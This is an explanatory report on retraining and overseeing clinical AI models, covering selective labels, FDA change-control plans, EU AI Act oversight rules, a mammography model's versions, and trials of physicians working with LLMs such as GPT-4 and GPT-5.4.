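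Another approach is to use similar untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this estimate as easiest when the treatment is new and only patients with an alert receive it. It is harder if some patients would have received the treatment anyway, and harder still if other AI tools or changes in standard care also affect who gets it. The method harms nobody because no patient loses a warning. But doctors often treat patients because they look ill in ways their charts don't show, so patients who seem similar in the data may have had very different risks.

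### Is it ethical to withhold a warning?

The most reliable way to learn the untreated risk is to hide the warnings for a random share of patients, who still receive all other care. Their outcomes show what happens without the AI and can be used for both retraining and testing. However, if correct warnings help 10% of the time, as in the Toronto estimate, hiding 100 correct warnings would leave about ten patients to suffer harm that staff could have prevented.

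Whether it is acceptable to hide a model's warnings for some patients, so that the model stays accurate, depends mainly on what the hospital already knows. Before anyone has shown that the warnings help, hiding them for half of the patients is an ordinary trial, and the false alarms may turn out to do more harm than the correct warnings do good. After a good trial has shown a benefit, hiding them means harming some patients to keep the model accurate for others. This would be hard to justify for sepsis, but easier for a prediction that a patient will miss an appointment.

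Adam and colleagues argue that hospitals would not accept randomised decisions, because clinicians would stop trusting a model that treated two similar patients differently. Hiding a correct prediction differs from giving a random one, but it also poses a practical problem, because a nurse who has come to rely on alerts may assume that a patient without one is safe. Staff should know that the system hides some warnings, and which patients it isn't covering.

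Several designs reduce the harm without removing it:

- During silent deployment, before launch, no clinician sees the warnings, so the hospital can collect uncontaminated outcomes without taking anything away. These data become dated.
- If the hospital introduces the system ward by ward in random order, the wards still waiting provide a comparison. It ends when the last ward joins.
- The hospital can randomise only patients whose risk is close to the cut-off, where the benefit of a warning is most doubtful. Their outcomes reveal little about the patients at highest risk.

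A hospital may also be able to avoid running a new trial for each version of a model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) recommends trial designs that help researchers assess later versions. The method has to account for how much users trust the model, because the model's effect depends on that trust. If a version with more false alarms makes nurses ignore correct alarms, the earlier trial's results may no longer apply.

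### Patients nobody followed up

Patients who receive a definitive test are rarely a random sample. Mullainathan, in *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy*, calls one version of this the selective labels problem, in which the process that produces the data also determines which cases get a label. An AI that influences who has a biopsy therefore affects which labeled cases are available to train it.

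Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients have cancer. The AI flags 100 patients, including 40 of those with cancer, and doctors biopsy only those 100. If the hospital records the other 900 as healthy, the AI appears to have found every cancer, when its true sensitivity is 80%. Retraining then treats the ten patients whose cancer was missed as healthy. The hospital could instead train only on patients who had a biopsy, but 40% of them have cancer, compared with 5% of all patients, so the new model may greatly overestimate the risk for everyone else.

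If a system stops recommending something, clinicians can no longer accept or override it, so no new feedback can show that stopping was a mistake. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. In their example, an organisation has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's referrals, and it learns to suggest fewer. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but their records show only that their heart failure deteriorated. Meanwhile, the override rate is low, so the system seems to be working well.

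The remedy is to have clinicians examine a random share of all cases without the AI. If a radiologist reads 10% of the 900 cleared scans, on average one of those 90 will show a missed cancer. During retraining, engineers can give each of the 90 scans a weight of ten to represent the ones she did not read. But there is a 35% chance that the sample contains no missed cancer, and she may overlook one that it does contain, so rare diseases need large samples.

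A second reading is also weaker evidence than a biopsy, but no doctor could justify doing 90 biopsies on apparently healthy people to find one cancer. Cancer registries can reveal some missed cases a year or two later, at no risk to the patient. Other outcomes are harder to trace. Singh and colleagues note that patients change insurers or go elsewhere for care, and that records capture hospital admissions and deaths much better than symptoms or gradual decline. They suggest occasionally testing recommendations that the system now rates poorly, comparing its advice with guidelines, and tracking what it has stopped recommending.

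### Correct advice that clinicians cannot follow

Clinicians sometimes override a model's advice because of workload, habit or inexperience rather than because the advice is bad. When enough clinicians reject good advice for lack of skill, a model that learns from their choices will stop giving it, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

In one example, an AI correctly advises 50 primary care clinicians to start SGLT2 inhibitors for patients with heart failure. But 35 of them refer the patients to a cardiologist instead, because they aren't confident enough to prescribe the drugs. A model that counts every response equally learns to favor referral and stops recommending the drugs. The danger is greatest with complex treatments, where clinicians may also need the most help.

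The proposed remedy is to give more weight to feedback from more capable clinicians. Suppose a skilled clinician's response counts three times as much as anyone else's. If 15 of 50 clinicians accept a recommendation and they are the only skilled ones, they have 45 votes against 35, and the model keeps it. If only 10 skilled clinicians accept it and the other 40 reject it, the vote is 40 to 30 against, and the model drops it. Weighting can therefore correct a mistaken majority only if that majority is small enough, and engineers have to choose the weights before they know which side is right.

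Weighting feedback by clinicians' skill is difficult because skill is hard to measure, and agreement with the model is a circular test. A hospital could instead ask clinicians to answer cases with known outcomes, without the AI, and score their answers. This takes time, and doctors may object if they suspect that their managers will see the scores. A doctor who does well on written cases may also lack the confidence to start a drug and deal with its side effects. Weighting also doesn't help when skilled clinicians override the model because they are busy. To detect those overrides, a hospital could check whether doctors reject the same recommendation more often on crowded days.

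Skilled clinicians can also share a bad habit. If the best doctors in an organisation all refer too few patients, giving their feedback more weight makes the model learn the habit faster. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing the model's advice with guidelines, results from other sites and patients' outcomes, because agreement among the organisation's own doctors would not reveal the mistake.

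## Who must approve a retrained model, and what oversight does the law require?

The Oslo team could update VIOLA-AI freely because it was not approved for clinical use. But a company that wants to sell such a model in the United States needs the FDA's authorisation first, and generally needs it again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily be such a change, because it alters which patients the model flags.

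This is the main reason most medical models stay fixed between releases. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) call the usual approach "build and freeze" in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*. The developer tests a model on a fixed dataset, reports the results and applies for approval. Freezing helps doctors because the published accuracy describes the model they are using, but it also preserves known errors.

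### Permission in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress gave companies the option of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA reviews together with the product. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

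Suppose a company sells a model that detects bleeding on head CT scans, and wants to retrain it every three months on scans that radiologists have corrected. The company's description of the changes might limit them to retraining to reduce false alarms, using new scans of adults from the same types of scanner. It would also state whether every hospital gets the same version and whether software installs it automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that companies limit how far such updates can go.

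A plan can also cover new sources of the same kind of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or better performance in a group of patients the product already covers. The product must keep its intended use. If the retrained model could also detect skull fractures, the company would need a new application before selling that feature. The FDA gives a similar hypothetical example, in which software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays becomes able to detect collapsed lungs.

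In the protocol, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. In the CT example, two radiologists might read each test scan without seeing the AI's output, with a third to settle disagreements. The FDA recommends that test scans generally come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and that developers have no access to those scans. It also asks whether errors in the reference standard are likely to coincide with the AI's errors. They would coincide if the company used radiologists' sign-offs as the reference standard, because those include AI errors that radiologists approved.

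The company has to set the pass mark in advance. Here it might require fewer false alarms and a loss of sensitivity of no more than three percentage points. Suppose the test includes 500 scans with a bleed. The original model finds 450 of them. The retrained model finds 452, including 20 that the original missed, but misses 18 that the original found. Sensitivity has risen by 0.4 points, but allowing for chance, the true change could be between a loss of 2.0 points and a gain of 2.8. The retrained model passes on sensitivity because a loss of 2.0 points is within the limit. With only 100 bleeds and the same proportions of gains and losses, the range would run from a loss of about five points to a gain of about six, and the model would fail.

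The FDA recommends comparing each version with both the previous one and the original. Without the comparison to the original, a model that lost three points every quarter could pass each time and be 12 points worse after a year. If a version fails, the company should record the failure and not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

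The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests would deal with those risks, and the combined effect of several changes. In the example, most corrections might come from a few keen hospitals, so the model could improve for their patients and get worse for others. The company could reduce this risk by applying the pass mark separately to each large group of patients.

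A company that can't follow its protocol will probably need a new application even if the change was in the plan. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard from the one it had promised, so it must apply again. The CT company would probably have to do the same if it ran short of radiologists and replaced the independent readings with ordinary sign-offs.

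The FDA approves the plan once, and the company approves each new version. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes made under the plan, even when the company later submits another application. Hospitals have no guaranteed say, because the FDA asks companies whether users will be able to decline an update but lets the companies decide. This is a reasonable way to allow frequent retraining, but it depends heavily on the company's own testing. The main deterrent to departing from the plan is that selling a product changed outside it is generally illegal, and the FDA can have such products seized.

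### Planned changes in the European Union

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not substantial if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in that assessment, so the quarterly retraining of a locked model could also avoid a new assessment.

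The documents must describe the planned changes and explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act does not set out a retraining and testing protocol in nearly as much detail as the FDA's guidance does. Companies must also satisfy the EU's separate rules on medical devices, under which an independent body checks all but the lowest-risk products.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

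Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate for the system, to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

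For medical AI, none of this requires a doctor to review every case, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement could comply. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Radiologists could be trained, warned about automation bias and allowed to override the AI, and might still approve 40 of its 100 errors. Green's critique of oversight policies applies here, because the Act requires the conditions for good oversight but no evidence that people catch the errors.

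These rules cover AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device. That includes most software that helps doctors diagnose disease or choose a treatment. A separate list in the Act adds other uses, including triaging emergency patients.

Article 2 exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research on a system before the system goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. A model that only designs molecules in a company's laboratory should therefore be exempt. The law firm Simmons & Simmons concludes more broadly in *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) that most uses of AI over a medicine's life cycle fall outside the high-risk rules.

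The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the separate list and August 2027 for medical devices, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the list and 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, hospitals in the EU that have doctors review AI output do so under other rules or their own policies, not Article 14.

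### AI that produces evidence about a drug

Drug regulators usually judge the drug, not the AI that helped develop it, but they need to know whether they can trust evidence that an AI produced. The FDA proposed a method for assessing this in January 2025, in a draft guidance called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance does not cover drug discovery and, like all FDA guidance, draft or final, is not legally binding.

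The method has seven steps. A company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the AI's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible enough for that role, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company can collect more evidence or give the model a smaller role.

Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose an AI predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose instead of staying overnight for observation. If the AI alone decides and the possible side effect is fatal, both factors are high. If a doctor also examines every participant, the AI has less influence, and the company could argue that it needs less evidence about the model, but that argument is sound only if the doctor would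 notice when the AI is wrong.

In January 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA published *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, which addresses this problem only in general terms. One of its ten principles is that performance assessments should evaluate the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. Under this principle, the company in the example would have to test the doctors working with the AI's predictions, as well as the predictions themselves. Other principles call for a clearly defined role for the AI, expertise from several disciplines, scheduled monitoring, and plain-language information about limitations and updates.

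The ten principles run to a page or two and set no pass marks or study designs. In *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, Bleifer (2026) notes that they are not formal guidance but expects them to lead to formal guidance from both agencies. For now, a company that wants to know how many doctors to test, or on how many cases, has to ask the regulator.

### Five versions of a mammography model

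Few studies follow a commercial model through its updates. One by Vasilev and colleagues followed Celsus Mammography, software that looks for signs of breast cancer, in a large programme run by Moscow's health department. Two of the researchers worked for the developer.

The team tested the model on 100 mammograms, half of them abnormal, and required an AUC of at least 0.81. After the first version failed, the developer enlarged the training dataset and changed the model's design, and the second version just reached the threshold. The model began running on patients' mammograms in March 2021, and eventually received them from 112 medical facilities, while the developer continued to update it.

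| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% | 73% |
| 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% | 89% |

The team repeated this test after updates that changed the model's architecture or functions. When the developer had only corrected coding errors, the team considered a repeat unnecessary and relied on routine monitoring to reveal any problems. Skipping the test was risky because a correction to the code that prepares the images, for example, could change the score of every mammogram. Running 100 stored cases again takes little effort.

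The model almost certainly improved on these 100 mammograms, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Vasilev and colleagues acknowledge that all their accuracy figures come from this small set. They also chose each version's cut-off using the same mammograms on which they measured its sensitivity and specificity, which makes both higher than they would be on new patients. With 50 mammograms in each group, sensitivity and specificity should both be even percentages, so the last version's 85% and 93% must come from a slightly different set or contain an error.

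The study also cannot show how much radiologists' feedback contributed to the higher accuracy. Thirty-three radiologists clicked "agree" or "disagree" 8,406 times, and agreed with the model in 79% of cases. The developer added features they requested, such as the detection of benign fibrocystic changes. But the same updates also included more training data and a different architecture, either of which could explain the improvement.

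An FDA plan might have stopped some of these releases. The new types of finding would probably have needed a new application unless the plan had listed them. Sensitivity fell from 92% to 85% between the last two versions, a difference of three or four of the 50 abnormal mammograms. That could easily be chance, but a pass mark like the one in the CT example would have blocked the release, because a test this small cannot rule out a loss of more than three points. A health service might still prefer the last version because it raises far fewer false alarms. It should decide how to weigh false alarms against sensitivity before the test, because a developer that chose afterwards could pick whichever measure improved.

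To monitor the AI on real patients, one expert scored its output each month on a random sample of 20 mammograms, later 80. The scores rose over time but dropped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of expert in month 15, but version 0.17.0 also arrived that month, so the new model may have been partly responsible. The team could have distinguished the two explanations by having both experts score the same sample from each version.

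The share of mammograms that the system failed to fully process fell from an average of 9% to 1%. In January 2023, Moscow's compulsory health insurance began paying for use of the system. The researchers did not record how many cancers doctors found or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests.

### Who is watching after release?

The FDA expects companies to monitor their products as they update them, but hospitals hold much of the information about errors. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) is based on Chow's interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early testing, so the finding reflects the projects' immaturity more than neglect. But the interviewers had looked for radiologists with an interest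 in AI, so ordinary departments may well have been monitoring less.

An earlier survey, which Chow and colleagues cite, had a similar result. In 2022, 58% of 185 respondents were not checking the AI's accuracy against the radiologists' diagnoses.

Radiologists who did check mostly compared the AI's results with old radiology reports by hand. Only one described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Many lacked the time, and some did the work unpaid. One objected that "agree" and "disagree" buttons are not monitoring, because some people never click and those who do tend to click on errors. The Moscow figure of 79% agreement has the same problem, since taking part was voluntary. Another radiologist said that the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring, and that nobody had defined what counts as an adverse event caused by AI. Without a definition, a hospital can't report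 such events consistently, and the company may never learn that an update has made things worse.

### Permission to reuse patients' data and doctors' corrections

A company needs patients' data to monitor its model and to retrain it. Two radiologists Chow interviewed described getting this data as an obstacle, because hospitals restrict what they share and approval can be slow. A doctor's right to see a scan for treatment does not automatically allow a company to train a product on it.

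In the United States, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows hospitals to share data without patients' permission once they have removed identifying details. To use identifiable data for research, a company generally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and an additional justification for health data. Explicit consent is one such justification, and scientific research with suitable safeguards can be another.

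Identifying details are easier to remove from a corrected scan than from an edited clinical note, which may mention a patient's job, village or relatives. Engineers also need patient codes to keep training and test data separate. Under the GDPR, coded data are still personal data for a hospital that can link the codes back to patients.

Corrections that include a doctor's name are personal data about that doctor, and a company could use them to score the doctor's skill. Corrections also have commercial value, and two of the radiologists thought companies should compensate hospitals for them, for example with a discount or paid research time. A hospital can settle these points in its contract with the company, including whether the company may use corrections for training as well as monitoring, and whether managers may see an individual doctor's record.

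## Do clinician-AI teams beat either party alone in controlled tests?

The EMA and the FDA want drug companies to test people and AI together, as well as the AI alone. Researchers in many fields have run experiments of this kind, some with doctors. On average, people do better with an AI than without one, an effect called augmentation. Synergy, where the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone, is much rarer. When the AI is the stronger of the two, the team tends to do worse than the AI alone.

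### Experiments from many fields

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and few used generative AI. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 would lift an average person to about the 70th percentile of people working without AI.

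In the 2024 analysis, the team's average performance relative to each party depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was better than the people but worse than the AI. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which was better than either alone.

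Synergy was probably possible in both tasks. If the people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird team came close to that limit, but the hotel team would have done better by copying the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why one team achieved synergy and the other didn't with the same AI. It also implies that synergy will become harder as AI improves, because the AI will be the stronger party in more tasks.

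The type of task also matters. Teams fell short of the better party by 0.27 when they chose between fixed options, but beat it by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Choosing a diagnosis resembles the fixed-option tasks, while writing a treatment plan is closer to the creative ones.

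In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 update included more experiments of this kind, and their teams improved more on people working alone and did better relative to the stronger party. The Dutch hospital's chest X-ray product divides work in roughly this way. But experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the division caused the better results.

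Showing people the reasons for the AI's advice made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis but was associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 analysis. The 2026 augmentation results also have a lopsided pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller than 0.53. Both analyses mix doctors with students and paid online participants, so they are a rough guide to medicine.

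### Pooled results from medicine

Two meta-analyses from 2026 cover clinicians who work with LLMs. The first, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that in studies with three groups, clinicians with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone. The evidence on speed was too limited to be useful, because the average difference across three studies was 0.4 minutes, but the true effect could be anywhere from four minutes saved to five minutes lost. Clinical documents were better with an LLM, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%.

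The other, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, covers diagnosis and triage. Bokov and colleagues cite both and conclude that clinicians with an LLM do better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. They also warn that the size of the gain varies between models, study designs and types of case, and that the risk of publication bias is substantial. The medical evidence is therefore consistent with the evidence from other fields, but a hospital cannot use an average over such different studies to predict how much its own doctors would gain.

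### Three trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran two early randomised trials with GPT-4, an LLM released in 2023. Newer models are far more capable, so the scores are out of date, but how physicians used the model is still instructive.

In the diagnosis trial, published in 2024, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual resources, and some could also use GPT-4. Their scores depended on the possible diagnoses they listed, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

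The physicians gained almost nothing from having access to a model that was much better at the task than they were. However, the trial measured the effect of having GPT-4 available, so physicians who ignored it still counted in the GPT-4 group. The figure for GPT-4 alone also comes from a small set of cases, so the 16-point difference is imprecise.

In the management trial, published in 2025, physicians decided what to do for a patient instead of making a diagnosis. According to a summary by Bokov and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. One possible reason for the better result is that a treatment plan has many parts, so a physician can add a forgotten blood test without giving up her own opinion, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means admitting that hers was wrong.

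*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives an opinion first. The trial enrolled US physicians in internal and family medicine between December 2024 and January 2025, and also used GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to make its own list of possible diagnoses, compare it with the physician's, and write a synthesis that criticised both and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians in the AI-first workflow saw the model's answer before giving their own, while those in the AI-second workflow answered first and then consulted the model.

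Physicians scored 85% in the AI-first workflow, 82% in the AI-second workflow and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Physicians did clearly better in both AI workflows than with conventional resources, but neither workflow beat the AI alone. The three-point difference between the workflows is little evidence that one order is better.

The AI-second workflow is attractive because the physician forms her opinion before the AI can influence it. But her opinion can also influence the AI, because an LLM's output depends on everything already in the conversation. If she has typed that she suspects a blood clot in the lung, the model becomes more likely to put a clot high on its own list, even if its instructions tell it to work independently. She may then take its agreement as confirmation when it partly reflects what she wrote. Software could avoid this by running the model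 on the case before she types anything and hiding the answer until she has given hers.

### 101 physicians with GPT-5.4

In April 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a trial with a much more recent model for a later version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025). The trial used questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists. The researchers chose 100 of these consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details to hide the patients' identities.

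To decide what a good answer should contain, the researchers had eight LLMs propose good and bad actions for each case, then merged duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 to 9 meant a plan should include the action, and a rating of 1 to 3 meant it should not. Ratings closer to either end of the scale meant the wrong choice could do more harm. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed it was.

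The main score, F1, combines recall, the share of needed actions that a plan includes, and precision, the share of the plan's rated actions that are appropriate. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones, and moderate errors 8 times as much. A plan that includes 20 minor actions but leaves out one whose absence could cause severe harm would therefore have a recall of 20/44, or 45%.

The participants were 101 attending physicians (fully trained, not residents) from across the United States, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two in each arm of the trial:

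- with conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works, but no AI
- with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4
- with any resource they liked, including the same chat window and commercial medical AI.

The order varied between physicians. There were 606 plans, 202 in each arm. Physicians scored modestly higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the conventional arm, but still lower than the leading LLMs working alone.

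Many physicians made little use of the assistant. The chat records cover 222 plans by 72 of the 101 physicians, with an average of 1.8 messages per plan. Plans with more messages did not score higher. Plans written with AI scored considerably better than those written without it, but this comparison was not randomized. More careful physicians may be more likely to consult the AI, or physicians may consult it more on certain kinds of cases, so Wu and colleagues treat the larger gap as exploratory.

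The table compares these trials with the hotel and bird experiments. The last column gives the team's result minus that of the AI alone.

| Study | AI | Participants and task | Augmentation | Synergy | Oversight effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 physicians, diagnosis | +2 points, may be chance | No | About −14 points |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | Physicians, patient management | Yes, but slower | Not shown | No clear gain |
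| Everett and colleagues, AI first | GPT-4, customised | US physicians, diagnosis | +10 points | No | −5 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | GPT-4, customised | US physicians, diagnosis | +7 points | No | −8 points |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 101 US physicians, patient management | Yes, modest | No | Negative, against leading LLMs |
| Hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | Predictive model | Non-medical, spotting fakes | +14 points | No | −4 points |
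| Bird pictures, in Vaccaro and colleagues | Predictive model | Non-medical, classification | +9 points | Yes | +17 points |

For the medical trials, the last column only approximates the effect of oversight. Measuring it directly would require clinicians to review the same output that the AI produces alone. In these trials, physicians wrote their own answers and used the AI for advice, so they could miss a good suggestion by not asking for it. A physician who starts with the AI's finished plan and deletes what she rejects would probably keep more of it. The negative numbers are therefore good evidence that physicians make poor use of AI advice, but weaker evidence that their review would make AI plans worse.

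### The suggestions that physicians left out

Wu and colleagues read the chat transcripts and found that GPT-5.4 had often suggested appropriate actions that physicians left out of their plans. Physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had not suggested. The researchers then calculated how each physician's plan would have scored with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions added. These combined plans scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the suggestions GPT-5.4 made in the chats.

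An invented case shows how this works. Suppose a patient needs ten equally important actions. With equal weights, the score is

F1 = 2 × needed actions named / (all actions named + all actions needed)

The physician names five needed actions and one wrong one, so she scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 10), or 0.63. The AI names six needed actions and one wrong one, and scores 0.71. Three of the needed actions are on both lists, so the combined plan has eight needed actions and two wrong ones, and scores 0.80.

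This result shows that physicians and GPT-5.4 had different gaps, so combining them could help. It doesn't show synergy, because no physician worked this way. The comparison also uses a weak version of the AI, since the model gives much less when a physician asks one narrow question than when a researcher provides the whole case and asks for a complete plan. In the invented case, GPT-5.4 alone would score 0.84 and beat the combined plan if it named eight needed actions and one wrong one.

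The combined plan also contains the AI's mistakes. In the example, it has two wrong actions instead of one, and its score rises only because the three extra needed actions outweigh the extra error. Accepting every suggestion would be a poor rule for a patient whose plan gained a dangerous drug. The calculation instead supports software that lists the AI's suggestions missing from the physician's plan and has her accept or reject each one. A trial could compare that arrangement with GPT-5.4 alone, using the same prompt for both.

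### How harmful were the AI's own plans?

Wu and colleagues used the same 100 cases, plus 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed, to estimate how often AI advice could harm someone. They focused on 20 recent LLMs and four medical products that search articles or guidelines before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four medical products had the lowest rates. Every system did worse on the variants.

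More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions are hard for a reviewing physician to spot because every item on the AI's list may be right. She has to think of the missing item herself, and she may have consulted the AI because the case was outside her specialty.

For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing. This carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, the worst system avoided about a third of the severe harm that inaction could cause, and the best avoided more than 90%.

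Beating "do nothing" is a weak test, since in practice a physician would make her own plan or wait for a specialist. The comparison is still useful because it measures the harm from delay. A hospital that rejects an AI because it is dangerous in 5% of cases should ask how many patients are harmed while they wait for an appointment. But the percentages come from selected cases and a strict scoring scheme, so they don't estimate how many patients AI advice actually harms.

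### AI systems that review one another

If physicians overlook the AI's omissions, another AI might catch them. Wu and colleagues tried having a model revise its own plan, having a second model revise the first model's plan, and having one model merge several models' independent plans.

Review improved the plans only when the last model was a strong one. A weaker model in that position could make them worse, as people did with the AI's verdicts in the hotel experiment. Plans also scored 2.6 points higher, on average, when the models came from different companies than when a model reviewed its own work. This fits the idea that a second reader helps most when its errors differ from the first reader's. The physicians in the trial did not review these plans, so we can't tell from these results whether an AI or a physician is the better reviewer.

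More review is not always better. In the study by Bokov and colleagues, LLMs acted as different specialists, gave separate opinions on published cases, and then revised a joint report until they agreed. The facts of the case supported the joint report better than a single role's reasoning, with the joint report averaging 2.39 out of 3 and the single role 1.74. But reports with one round of revision scored 2.53 overall, compared with 2.42 for two rounds and 2.44 for three or more. The extra rounds may not have caused the lower scores, because the LLMs kept revising when they disagreed.

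Producing the joint report also took much more computation than producing a single opinion. A fairer comparison would give one model the same amount of computation to write several answers and choose the best. An LLM also did the scoring, and it could miss the same errors as the models it graded.

### Medical images

LLM trials do not represent all medical AI. Radiologists and pathologists have years of training in reading images and, like the people who classified birds, may be working with an AI that is useful but no better than they are. Synergy is most likely under these conditions.

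*Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of models that take both images and text. Physicians diagnosed more accurately with these models than without them, but the evidence on how well the models diagnose alone was conflicting. If the models alone are no better than physicians alone, a team that beats the physicians beats both parties. Finding out whether this happens in a particular task requires testing the physicians, the model and the team on the same images.

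Physicians can also contribute without reviewing the AI's output, as in the small lung cancer study where a pathologist's score was one of the model's inputs. The formula gives each source a fixed weight, so nobody has to decide when to trust the AI. However, the study did not test the pathologist alone, so the combined model's improvement over the model without pathology data is not evidence of synergy.

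### From written cases to patients

The comparisons of physicians with and without AI are the most reliable part of this evidence. In each trial, both groups worked on the same cases and were scored the same way, so flaws in the cases or scoring affect both, but the comparison with AI alone is less evenly matched.

In the trial with GPT-5.4, even the AI working alone relied on facts that a primary care doctor had gathered, and the researchers had added details where a case was incomplete. Other written cases also come with the facts already gathered. A physician examining a patient may notice that he is short of breath or has misunderstood his prescription, but she loses that advantage in a written test.

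The scoring may also favour LLMs over physicians. LLMs proposed the list of possible actions, and precision counts only actions on the list, so a physician gets no credit for a good idea that no LLM proposed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated grader often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A busy physician may tell a patient in person to come back if he gets worse but not write it down, whereas an LLM can easily add the sentence. The instructions asked physicians to be complete, but part of the AI's lead may still come from writing more things down.

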